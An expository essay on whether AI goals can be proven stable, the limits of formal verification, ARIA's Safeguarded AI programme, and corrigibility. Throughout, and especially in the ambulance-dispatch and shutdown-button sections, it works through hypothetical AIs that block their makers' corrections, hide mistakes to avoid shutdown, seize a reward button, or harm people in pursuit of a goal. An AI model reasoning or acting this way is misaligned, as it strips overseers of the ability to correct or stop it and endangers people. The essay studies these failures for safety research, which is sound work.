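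Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an AI that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. Let P be the set of behaviours that count as safe, and let Φ be a rule that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). He makes four assumptions:

- A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe.
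- If two programs behave in the same way, so do their successors.
- The successor of a program that never gives any output is also unsafe.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

His theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x belongs to this set:

{x : x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe}

Rice's theorem applies because whether a program belongs to the set depends only on how it behaves, and some programs belong while others do not. The program with no output belongs because both it and its successor are unsafe, but the safe program with an unsafe successor does not.

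The theorem is correct, but it does not support Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it answers every possible input, and each successor answers only the input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that a program is safe can predict, without any calculation, that its successor won't be. The undecidable question is whether the program is safe in the first place.

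A different example does support his conclusion. Suppose a program is safe if it answers question 1 correctly, and its successor answers question 1 with whatever the program would have said to question 2. We may know that the program gets question 1 right and still have no general way to tell whether it will ever answer question 2. So for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide in general whether an AI known to be safe will still be safe after the change.

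### Programs that come with proofs

The theorem still concerns an algorithm that must give the right answer for every program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it may not apply to an AI that can choose only from a fixed set of permitted changes, though such an AI would lose some of its ability to improve itself. He also discusses proof-carrying code, in which a program must prove that it is safe before it can act, but objects that the AI could not take safe actions whose proofs were too complicated, and that checking the AI again after each change still provides no general guarantee.

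His objection about complicated proofs is right, but the one about guarantees goes too far. If the axioms are true and the checker works, every program that the checker accepts has the property its proof describes. Rice's theorem means that the checker will never accept some safe programs, because nobody can find proofs for them, but this does not weaken the guarantee for accepted programs.

How much this matters depends on how many good programs come with proofs that someone can find. Chip makers can find proofs because they plan a design and its proof together. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and nobody writes a proof alongside. Yudkowsky's reply to Rice's theorem is sound, but it assumes that people can build a highly capable AI in a form that they or the AI can prove things about, which nobody has shown. Löb's theorem also remains a problem, because a proof that a successor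 is safe has to cover how that successor will approve its own successors.

A practical alternative is to replace proofs with limited tests. Moser and colleagues show that an AI can reliably find an improvement if it has a finite list of proposals and runs each one for a limited time. This guarantees an improvement only in the test score, and they construct a series of updates that each raise the test score but lower the true score. For example, if the paperclip company tests each new version by simulating one year of production, each version might make slightly more paperclips in that year by putting off more maintenance, while the factory's total production over its lifetime falls.

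### Legg and the limits of mathematical analysis

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote a blog post called "Unprovability of friendly AI" in September 2006. Any proof of Friendliness would require formalising it, and Goertzel and Pitt cite Legg's writing on the subject for the point that this is harder than it might seem.

In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical study of prediction algorithms once they are more than moderately complex. He thought this also limited what mathematics could establish about intelligent systems in general. If an AI has to predict the world very well to be useful, people may be unable to prove that it will predict that well.

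A proof of goal stability does not have to show that an AI will predict well. If the paperclip AI's predictions were terrible, its goal would still be stable, but it would be bad at making paperclips. Legg's result is a bigger problem for proving that an AI will produce good results, because an AI with excellent values and poor predictions could do a lot of damage.

### Self-modifying systems in 2026

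Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, designed a theoretical system called the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help it achieve its goals. Today's self-rewriting programs mostly use tests instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions with higher scores on programming tests. They find that a version's score does not reliably predict how good its descendants will be. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, whose subtitle presents the method as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

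Proof plays a part in some self-modifying systems. The agent in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) searches for mathematical proofs and can rewrite its own tools and methods. A fixed version of Lean checks every proof, so the agent cannot judge its own success. People can therefore trust a proof that Lean has accepted without trusting the agent, however many times it has rewritten itself.

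This works because Lean checks each finished proof without using any information about the agent that wrote it. A proof from an agent with a completely different goal could pass the same check. To use Lean to protect the agent's goal, someone would first have to define, in Lean's language, what it means for the next version of the agent to have that goal.

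## What stable goals leave undecided about human values

If mathematicians overcame every obstacle to proving goal stability, an engineer could prove that any AI with a precisely stated goal would still have that goal after a billion rewrites. This would not settle whether to switch the AI on, because the same kind of proof would work whether the goal was good or terrible for people.

### Four kinds of AI

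A goal can be stable or unstable, and it can be good or bad for people, which gives four combinations.

| | Good goal | Bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | An AI runs a country's hospitals. It cares about everything that matters to patients, and still does after every rewrite. | The paperclip AI wants only paperclips, for ever. |
| **Unstable** | The hospital AI starts with the same good goal, but a faulty rewrite replaces "patients who recover" with "patients who leave". It begins to discharge people who are still ill. | Criminals build an AI to empty bank accounts. After a faulty rewrite, it wants only to find large prime numbers. |

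Neither goal stability nor agreement with human values implies the other, but the two may tend to occur together, since a team that is very careful about one might also be careful about the other.

Stable goals help the patients in the first hospital, but the bank's customers were lucky that their AI's goals were unstable, and nobody should count on such luck. A powerful AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers would still seek a lot of computers and electricity, and would give no weight to the people already using them.

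A stable goal that is almost right could be worse than the goal of making paperclips. Suppose the function U correctly measures how well people's lives go, but an engineer mistakenly adds a minus sign, so the AI maximises −U. A stability proof that works for any goal also works for this one, and the AI will try forever to make people's lives as bad as possible. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought the easiest way to build an evil AI was to attempt a Friendly one and "get the sign of something wrong". Muehlhauser wanted to know how common such designs are among those close to Friendly AI. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October 2013, he gave this question as one reason to do technical research, since he did not expect anyone to answer it through philosophy alone.

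### Smiles, large and small

A goal that works well in a weak AI can be disastrous in a strong one, even if it contains no typing error. In the 2004 chat that Metaqualia quoted, Yudkowsky said that the same invariant might lead a young AI to make people happy and a self-improving AI to cover the universe with tiny smiley faces.

Let U be the number of smiling faces in existence, where anything with the right shape counts as a face. The AI can choose between two plans:

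- **Make people happy.** With better medicine, music and jokes, the AI can get 6 billion people to smile, so U is 6 × 10^9.
- **Build a factory for microscopic faces.** Each face weighs 10^-15 kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, so a tonne of plastic makes 10^18 of them. If the factory fails, people stop the AI and it gets nothing.

| | Chance that the factory works | Expected smiles from the factory | Expected smiles from happy people | Choice |
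|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 1 in a trillion | 10^6 | 6 × 10^9 | Happy people |
| Strong AI | 90% | 9 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^9 | Factory |

The weak AI and the strong one have exactly the same utility function, U. Expected utility also depends on which actions are available and how likely each outcome is, and these change as the AI becomes more capable. A proof that U never changes would hold for both AIs and every version in between.

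The two plans are equally good when the factory's chance of success is 6 × 10^9 / 10^18, or six in a billion. An AI with a slightly higher chance would build the factory and almost certainly fail, which might give its makers a useful warning. They would get no warning if a single large upgrade raised the AI's chance of success from one in a trillion to 90 per cent.

The strong AI would also have a reason to use people as raw material, because a 50-kilogram person can supply at most one smile, but the matter in that person's body would make 5 × 10^16 microscopic faces.

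Its makers could change the goal so that only living people's smiles count, but the AI might then paralyse everyone's facial muscles in a grin. If they changed it again to count only people who feel happy, the AI might keep everyone happy all day in a little jar, a possibility *Dreams of Friendliness* raises. More generally, Yudkowsky writes there that a superintelligence will look for ways to reach its goal that its makers did not have in mind. He adds that optimising strongly for only some humane values does not ensure a good result overall.

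*AI risk, new executive summary* makes a similar point about a spam filter. People who ask for a program to filter out spam take for granted that it should not kill everyone. A powerful AI would need that condition in its goal.

The smile AI would pass every test while it was weak. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee for what it covers but was suspicious of attempts to stretch it further. If someone draws a thousand good items from a well-mixed barrel, the next one will very probably be good too. But a real-world trial after ten thousand simulated ones is not a draw from the same barrel, and becoming superintelligent would change many conditions at once.

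Jacob, another participant, doubted that a system would suggest good policies ten thousand times and then suggest a terrible one. He thought a system careless enough to do so would probably not work well in the first place. This is a reasonable point about malfunctions, but the smile AI builds the factory because it has correctly worked out how to get the most smiles.

### The reward button

In a 2005 example, Yudkowsky describes an AI that provably maximises its reward channel. The example ends in catastrophe even if "reward channel" still means what the AI's makers intended, which is the reward they deliver by pressing a button.

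Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 for every year in which the button stays pressed, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that people will stop pressing it for good. If the AI serves them well, it can expect a total reward of about 100. If it seizes the button and defends it against everyone, it can expect the reward to last a million years. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the AI does better by seizing the button whenever its chance of success is above one in 10,000.

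People could make themselves more reliable, but this would not help much. If the yearly chance that they stop fell to 0.1 per cent, good service would be worth about 1,000, and the AI would still seize the button if its chance of success were more than one in 1,000. The proof of stability would only guarantee that the AI kept pursuing the reward.

### The same formula with a different meaning

An AI can also keep its goal's formula while the formula's meaning changes. Peter de Blanc (2011), at the Singularity Institute, studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An AI uses a model of the world, which he calls an ontology, to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the AI replaces the model with a better one, the original goal may no longer be well defined, and the AI has to resolve this crisis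 before it can plan.

Imagine that engineers in 1780 built an AI to put as much caloric as possible into water. Caloric was a weightless fluid that many scientists of the time believed to be the substance of heat. The AI later discovers that there is no such fluid and that heat is the motion of molecules. It must then choose between warming 1,000 litres of water by 10 degrees and warming 10 litres by 80 degrees. Its choice depends on how it translates "caloric":

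- **Heat energy:** the first job scores 10,000 litre-degrees and the second scores 800, so it picks the first.
- **Rise in temperature:** the first job scores 10 and the second scores 80, so it picks the second.
- **The fluid itself:** both jobs score zero, so it has no reason to prefer either.

The instruction "maximise caloric" is still in the AI's code in all three cases, so a proof that the code never changes would not show which job the AI will do.

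A competent AI has a reason to protect both the formula and the meaning of its goal, because a change in either would usually lead to worse results by its present standards. But this argument works only if the present meaning already determines how the goal applies to the new case. The engineers of 1780 never considered whether caloric meant energy or temperature in a world without caloric, so there is no original answer for the AI to protect. De Blanc argued that AI systems need a well-defined procedure for such cases and compared some possible approaches.

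Words that matter to human values could cause the same trouble. An AI that protects "people" might learn how to copy a mind into a computer, and its understanding of the word might not settle whether a copy counts as a person. It could give the copies no protection or decide that a billion of them outvote everyone else. Either answer might be disastrous, even with the formula unchanged.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep checking a formal specification as they revise their models. For example, if traffic patterns change and a delivery agent's safety margin drops, the checker can reject risky updates. This checking should help when the specification still makes sense in the new model, as "do not hit pedestrians" does when traffic gets heavier. It would not settle how the heating AI should translate "caloric".

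### Internal and physical Friendliness

In March 2010 Goertzel proposed two terms to distinguish what an AI is trying to do from what happens as a result. An AI is "internally Friendly" if the right things happen inside it, and "physically Friendly" if it has good effects on the world. He drew the distinction after Yudkowsky commented that an earlier version of Goertzel's post had misdescribed the planned proof.

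In that comment, which *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* quotes, Yudkowsky writes that the proof would show, roughly, that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it will preserve this property, including the part about preserving it, as it modifies itself. He adds that the proof "isn't proof of a physically good outcome".

An AI could satisfy that theorem and still do great harm because its beliefs were false. If it wanted to cure influenza and believed that drinking bleach would do so, it would poison its patients while trying to maximise the right function. The paperclip AI could satisfy the theorem and do great harm even if its beliefs were true, because the theorem does not require the goal function to be a good one. "Internally Friendly" is therefore a slightly generous name for what the theorem establishes.

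Goertzel worried less about proving internal Friendliness than about connecting it to physical Friendliness. A proof about the physical world has to assume some laws of physics, which may turn out to be wrong. He compared the best proof anyone could hope for to a proof in the 1800s that nuclear weapons were impossible. Such a proof might have followed correctly from the physics of the day.

The gap would narrow if the people were inside the computer too. Goertzel imagined an AI sharing a large computer with uploaded human minds, which would make the AI's whole world as predictable as its own program. A proof about the inside of the computer could then cover what happened to the people. But someone in the physical world could still attack the computer, so even this proof would depend on events it did not cover.

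In a 2006 paper that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, Goertzel argued that the world's complexity places limits on the idea of AI Friendliness. A proof about outcomes could show very little if it ignored the environment, since almost any action is harmful in some environment. Taking the environment into account would require a formal description of it, which for the hospital AI would have to cover the patients, staff, drug suppliers and whatever diseases might appear next year.

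In 2010 he suggested making predictability part of an AI's goal. His Simple Optimization Machine (SOMA) would pursue its main goal within certain limits and also try to make its success at this simple to estimate. Designers would choose how much weight to give each aim. They could also require the estimate to be simple enough for a well-educated person to follow.

SOMA might avoid plans that nobody could evaluate, but it might also make the world simpler than people would like. Identical patients in identical rooms are easier to predict than people who live as they please, and a solar system full of identical smiley faces would be easier still. Predictability is therefore useful only alongside a main goal that is already close to what people want.

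Later in 2010, Goertzel had more general doubts. The economist Robin Hanson's post *Goertzel on Friendly AI* quotes him as "quite unconvinced" that provably safe general AI is feasible, partly because he thought the goal of safety or Friendliness was hard to pin down. He expected general AI systems to be somewhat unpredictable, and thought people would learn more about the systems' ethics by studying early ones.

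### What "provably secure" means

Cryptographers have much more experience than AI researchers with proofs about safety, and their experience is a reason for caution about such proofs. Muehlhauser made this comparison in 2013 in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He began with an encryption system that Michael Rabin proved secure in 1979, in the sense that anyone who could efficiently break it could also efficiently factor a large number.

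For example, let n be 77, the product of the secret primes 7 and 11. To encrypt the message 10, the sender squares it to get 100, divides by 77 and sends the remainder, 23. To read the message, someone has to find a number whose square leaves the remainder 23. There are four below 77: 10, 32, 45 and 67.

Suppose an attacker has a machine that can find these numbers. The attacker picks 10, works out 23 and gives it to the machine. If the machine returns 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, which is one of the secret primes. If the machine returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries again with another number. Breaking the system is therefore at least as hard as factoring n.

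Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker might trick the user into doing what the machine does. The attacker sends 23, gets the user to decrypt it, and uses the reply to find 11, following the same reasoning as the proof. Rabin's theorem is still true, but his definition of security did not cover a user who could be tricked.

Muehlhauser gave other examples. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying the error messages it sent after failed attacks. Attackers have also worked out secrets from a computer's power use or electromagnetic radiation, which security proofs usually ignore. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" digital signature whose four-page proof contained an error, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break the signature.

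Muehlhauser concluded that nobody can be completely certain that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the proof contains no mistakes. He thought friendliness would be much harder to define than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, and people are notoriously bad at philosophy. Staff at MIRI therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". They said instead, "If we prove it correct, it might work", and that without a proof it definitely would not. The history of encryption supports the first claim well but does not establish the second, which needs a separate argument about how errors build up over many rewrites.

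Wei Dai had raised the same worry on LessWrong, drawing a comparison with cryptography. He feared that researchers would prove an AI design safe and then find that the proof, or its formal definition of "safety", was wrong. Cryptographers still made such mistakes after decades of work. He thought proving an AI Friendly would be even more error-prone, and that there would not be decades to refine the methods.

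Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, quoted Dai's comment in a critique of the Singularity Institute and thought it understated the danger. As the LessWrong discussion of his first objection records, he separated several things that could go wrong:

- The formal goal does not match the values the programmers had in mind.
- The formal goal matches those values, but the values themselves lead to a catastrophe that nobody foresaw.
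- The goal is safe, but the AI's model of the world has a flaw that appears only after the AI has changed its surroundings a great deal.

He asked readers to imagine that the institute had a formal argument for its AI's Friendliness and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He would still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, though he admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail if people cannot test and correct them. By contrast, Yudkowsky had hoped in 2005 for about 90 per cent confidence that an invariant would match its makers' intentions.

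One commenter replied that building an AI without trying to make it Friendly would be even worse. If careful work succeeded 10 per cent of the time and careless work 1 per cent, careful work would be ten times as likely to succeed but would still fail 90 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to prefer careful work, but not to switch on the resulting AI. The commenter also assumes that all failures are equally bad. If careful attempts more often produced an AI with a misplaced minus sign, they could do more harm on average even if they succeeded more often.

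### Guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, tries to apply mathematical proof to an AI's effects on the world. It argues that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as today's infrastructure, and should then meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

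The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant piece of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a page from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the resulting certificate as an argument, which a computer can check efficiently, that an AI controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. A specification might limit how much likelier the AI makes some harm than it would be if the AI did nothing:

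P(harm | the AI acts) − P(harm | the AI does nothing) ≤ ε

For an AI that manages an electricity grid, the harm might be a blackout. Suppose that in the model, the chance of a blackout this year is 2 per cent if the AI does nothing, and ε is 0.1 percentage points. The certificate then guarantees a risk of at most 2.1 per cent in the model. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the model leaves out something that would cause a blackout, the real risk could be about 7 per cent. A tighter proof could reduce the 2.1 per cent bound but not the 5 per cent chance of an omission.

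This kind of certificate comes closer to physical Friendliness than a proof of goal stability does. It would apply even to an AI with bad goals, as long as the controller's actions satisfied the specification. But it requires someone to model the world and define harm.

Andrew Dickson criticised the approach in the online post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, pointing out that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not directly to the world. Engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars used formal methods to show that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they did not prove that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software error would therefore lower a 50 per cent chance of failure only to about 40 per cent.

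Dickson thought that the most serious AI threats were far too complex to model. To prove that a new virus was harmless, someone might need to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proofs about DNA would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He liked the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

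One reply to Dickson was that Dalrymple and colleagues had asked for something narrower. For example, one could prove that a DNA synthesiser would not make any pathogen on a given list, without simulating a human body. This is a fair answer for known pathogens, but it would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Stephen Omohundro, who had co-written one of the papers Dickson criticised, gave a broader defence. He argued that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they do not need to verify every possible system. He thought that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. To protect infrastructure from attack, he wanted trusted checkers to accept a design from an untrusted AI only if it came with a proof. He also reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. That forecast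 has come true, but Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, and thought the harder work was modelling the world and writing specifications.

Another commenter, a supporter of software that carries its own proofs, explained why specifications are hard even inside computers. Engineers could prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of normal requests, they would have to describe everything that might go wrong in every system the program could affect. It is therefore much harder to prove that a program won't harm the outside world than to prove that the program itself is safe from outside harm.

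Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. For example, Young finds that when an AI has to check the meaning of its own behaviour, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Omohundro's reply still partly holds, because engineers might be able to stick to the easier cases.

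### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without harm. The programme he then led aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify its safety.

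AI improved faster than the programme had planned for. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

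The programme also dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get equally powerful AI without one.

Nora Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, after taking over as director. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects and will end in late 2027. This work has a good precedent in an American military research programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

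The change moves the programme towards software problems, where Dickson's objections are weakest because software is itself a system of symbols. But it also moves the programme away from guarantees about what a powerful AI will do to the world. Ammann does not expect verification to make alignment unnecessary, and writes that what the programme can get out of AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

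She argues that as AI takes over finding proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds research on how people with different preferences can agree on acceptable risks. She hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", a goal similar to coherent extrapolated volition but less ambitious.

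One specification for the electricity grid might limit every building's risk of a blackout to 1 per cent a year. Another might allow 3 per cent for homes to get hospitals down to 0.1 per cent. A verifier could certify a controller for either one, but people would first have to decide how much extra risk to homes they would accept to protect hospitals.

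## When stable goals resist correction, and what trained models show

If an AI's makers give it a slightly wrong goal, a proof that the AI will keep that goal is bad news, because the AI will keep their mistake too.

Suppose a city's engineers build an AI to send out ambulances, and want it to save as many lives as possible. Call this goal V. Lives saved are hard to count, so they give the AI a different goal, U, which is to reach as many calls as possible within eight minutes. The AI soon neglects distant villages, because an ambulance that goes to one village could have reached two calls in the city. The engineers notice and decide to replace U with V. The AI predicts next year's results:

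| | Calls reached in time (U) | Lives saved (V) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps U | 9,500 | 300 |
| The engineers install V | 8,000 | 400 |

The AI can accept the update or try to block it. An attempt to block it has a 90 per cent chance of working, and if it fails, the engineers install V anyway. The AI compares the two options by its present goal:

- **Accept:** 8,000
- **Block:** 0.9 × 9,500 + 0.1 × 8,000 = 9,350

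The AI therefore tries to block the update, even though blocking it lowers the expected number of lives saved from 400 to 310. The AI may know that the engineers meant V, but U gives no weight to their intent, so this knowledge only helps the AI predict what they will do.

The engineers could threaten to scrap the AI if they caught it trying to block an update. A failed attempt would then be worth nothing to the AI, so it would try only if its chance of success was above 8,000/9,500, or about 84 per cent. A weak AI would therefore accept the update and look cooperative, even if it had the same goal as a much stronger AI that would try to block the update.

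### The corrigibility problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with outside correction. Such an AI must let its programmers change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new systems.

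The last condition also requires stability, but in the AI's acceptance of correction rather than in its first goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced this work, described corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". MIRI, which had done the most to promote provable goal stability, was therefore also looking for an AI whose goal people could change.

Soares and colleagues object to fixing this by adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or disabling the button. They argue that the AI would still gain by misleading people, so it would search for ways to do so that fell outside the penalty's definition of deception. In their view, building a system that runs such a search is already a mistake, even if the programmers expect it to find nothing. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating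 coil.

Another fix is to give the AI a second goal that takes over when someone presses the button. Suppose the ambulance AI scores one point per call while it is running, and c points for shutting down if someone presses the button. Normally, the chance of a press is 20 per cent. The AI can hide its mistakes, which lowers the chance to 5 per cent, or do something alarming, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either action would make it miss 100 calls.

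| Reward for shutting down (c) | Expected score if it does neither | If it hides its mistakes | If it alarms people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,600 | **8,930** | 940 |
| 9,500 | **9,500** | 9,405 | 9,490 |
| 20,000 | 11,600 | 9,930 | **18,940** |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the AI manipulates people into leaving the button alone, and if it is too high, the AI frightens them into pressing it. Only a reward close to what the AI expects to earn by continuing to run removes both incentives. That amount changes with the AI's prospects, so it would rise if the AI unexpectedly won a lottery.

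A method called utility indifference, due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. Let U_N be the AI's normal goal, U_S its goal of shutting down, and a its first action. If someone presses the button, the AI receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a] − E[U_S | button pressed; a]

The AI then expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up even one call to change the chance that someone does. Soares and colleagues prove this for a simple model with two actions and one observation, and also that the AI will shut down when it sees someone has pressed the button. But they find two serious faults in the method.

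First, the AI has no reason to make the systems it builds shut down when the button is pressed. Suppose it writes the software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machines stop safely on command would take an extra hour of work. If the AI skips this work, shutting down will go badly and U_S will be low. But the correction rises to make up the loss, so the AI doesn't spend the extra hour.

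The second fault gives the AI a reason to press its own button. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, making the expected score without a press 10. The correction gives the AI that same score after a press, so it builds the arm and gets 10 either way. A more powerful AI of this kind might take wild gambles and arrange to shut down whenever it lost.

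In 2015 Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had solved the problem, and later work has broadened it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from a more general result about agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its model, an agent earns nothing after it shuts down, but it still earns a small positive reward in some states that people would consider catastrophic. An agent in such a state always gains by delaying shutdown by one more step.

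People also disagree about what a solution should do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button and does not try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing the press, since an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. It also makes the requirement to shut down depend on the circumstances. The ambulance AI, for instance, should probably obey the engineers but not a hacker who sends a shutdown request during a flood.

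### Goals as evidence of what someone meant

A defender of stability can reply that the engineers should have made permanent a procedure for finding the right goal, rather than the goal itself, and let the AI revise its stated goal as it learned more from the procedure. Yudkowsky proposed a design of this kind in *Creating Friendly AI*. He noted that an AI that is certain of its goals will stop a programmer from deleting one of them. The ambulance AI blocks the update for the same reason.

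Yudkowsky then imagined a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he protests, it answers that a new goal would mean fewer copies. In a second version, the AI's deeper goal is to satisfy the programmer with its goal system, so it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. A third version accepts the correction, but only after it has converted the American Midwest. The fourth version checks before acting, because a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

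The fourth version depends on what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics. He distinguished three ways for an AI to think of its goal:

- **"Achieve whatever is stored under the name 'Friendliness'."** The AI can succeed by storing something easier there.
- **"Achieve this description."** The AI will not tamper with the description, but will not let the programmers improve it either. Yudkowsky called such an AI "too stable".
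- **"Achieve the thing that this description is trying to describe."** The description is now a hypothesis, and what the programmers say is evidence about it.

He illustrated the third way with an example in which an AI is 90 per cent sure that a plan is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible cases, the plan is Friendly in 90,000 and unFriendly in 10,000. The AI expects the programmers to object in 9,000 of the unFriendly cases but, by mistake, in only 9 of the Friendly ones. If they object, the chance that the plan is unFriendly rises from 10 per cent to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9 per cent, which is enough to make the AI drop the plan.

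The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to keep listening to the people who can teach it. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has only an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. The AI can raise that chance by learning more.

Yudkowsky also saw ways this could fail. If the "probability" of each goal is just a number that certain signals raise or lower, the AI may come to pursue the signals. A young AI's trust is also circular, because it believes its programmers largely on their own word. He thought this harmless as long as the programmers are reliable. But if the AI finds independent reasons to distrust them, their assurances will not help, since untrustworthy programmers would say the same things.

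The ambulance AI would do much better with this design. It would treat "reach calls within eight minutes" as a clue to what the engineers wanted, and their attempt to install V as a much stronger clue.

### A first version that can replace itself

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he had seen early on that an AI with a constant utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function". He therefore needed a correctable utility function that would stay correctable when the AI modified itself. Coherent extrapolated volition was meant to provide this. He called it an initial dynamic, meaning a first procedure, and said its purpose was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want".

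This affected what he put into the first procedure. He left out some ideas he had for a pleasant future, such as a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time, partly because they were guesses and partly because rules are often harder to remove than to add. He also changed his mind about requiring compromise between people's wishes. He argued that if any change to the procedure requires a compromise, people can hardly ever get rid of the compromise rule, because removing it would require a compromise too.

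The programmers' first version would not have to be exactly right, but it would have to work well enough to answer a very hard question about what humanity wants. Some mistakes would also prevent their own repair. Suppose the procedure gives far too much weight to strong feelings. Ten people who feel ten times as strongly as everyone else would count as 100 and outvote 90 others. If those ten like the rule, they would also win the vote on whether to change it.

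### An AI that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell's proposal is the best-known recent version of the idea. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists its three principles: the AI's only objective is to fulfil human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) showed why such an AI might let people turn it off. In the game, the AI has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a person decide whether to switch the AI off.

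Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks, a sensible person will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI therefore asks, because the person knows better than it does whether the plan is good.

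This incentive shrinks as the AI becomes more certain, and can vanish if people make mistakes:

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 9.49 |

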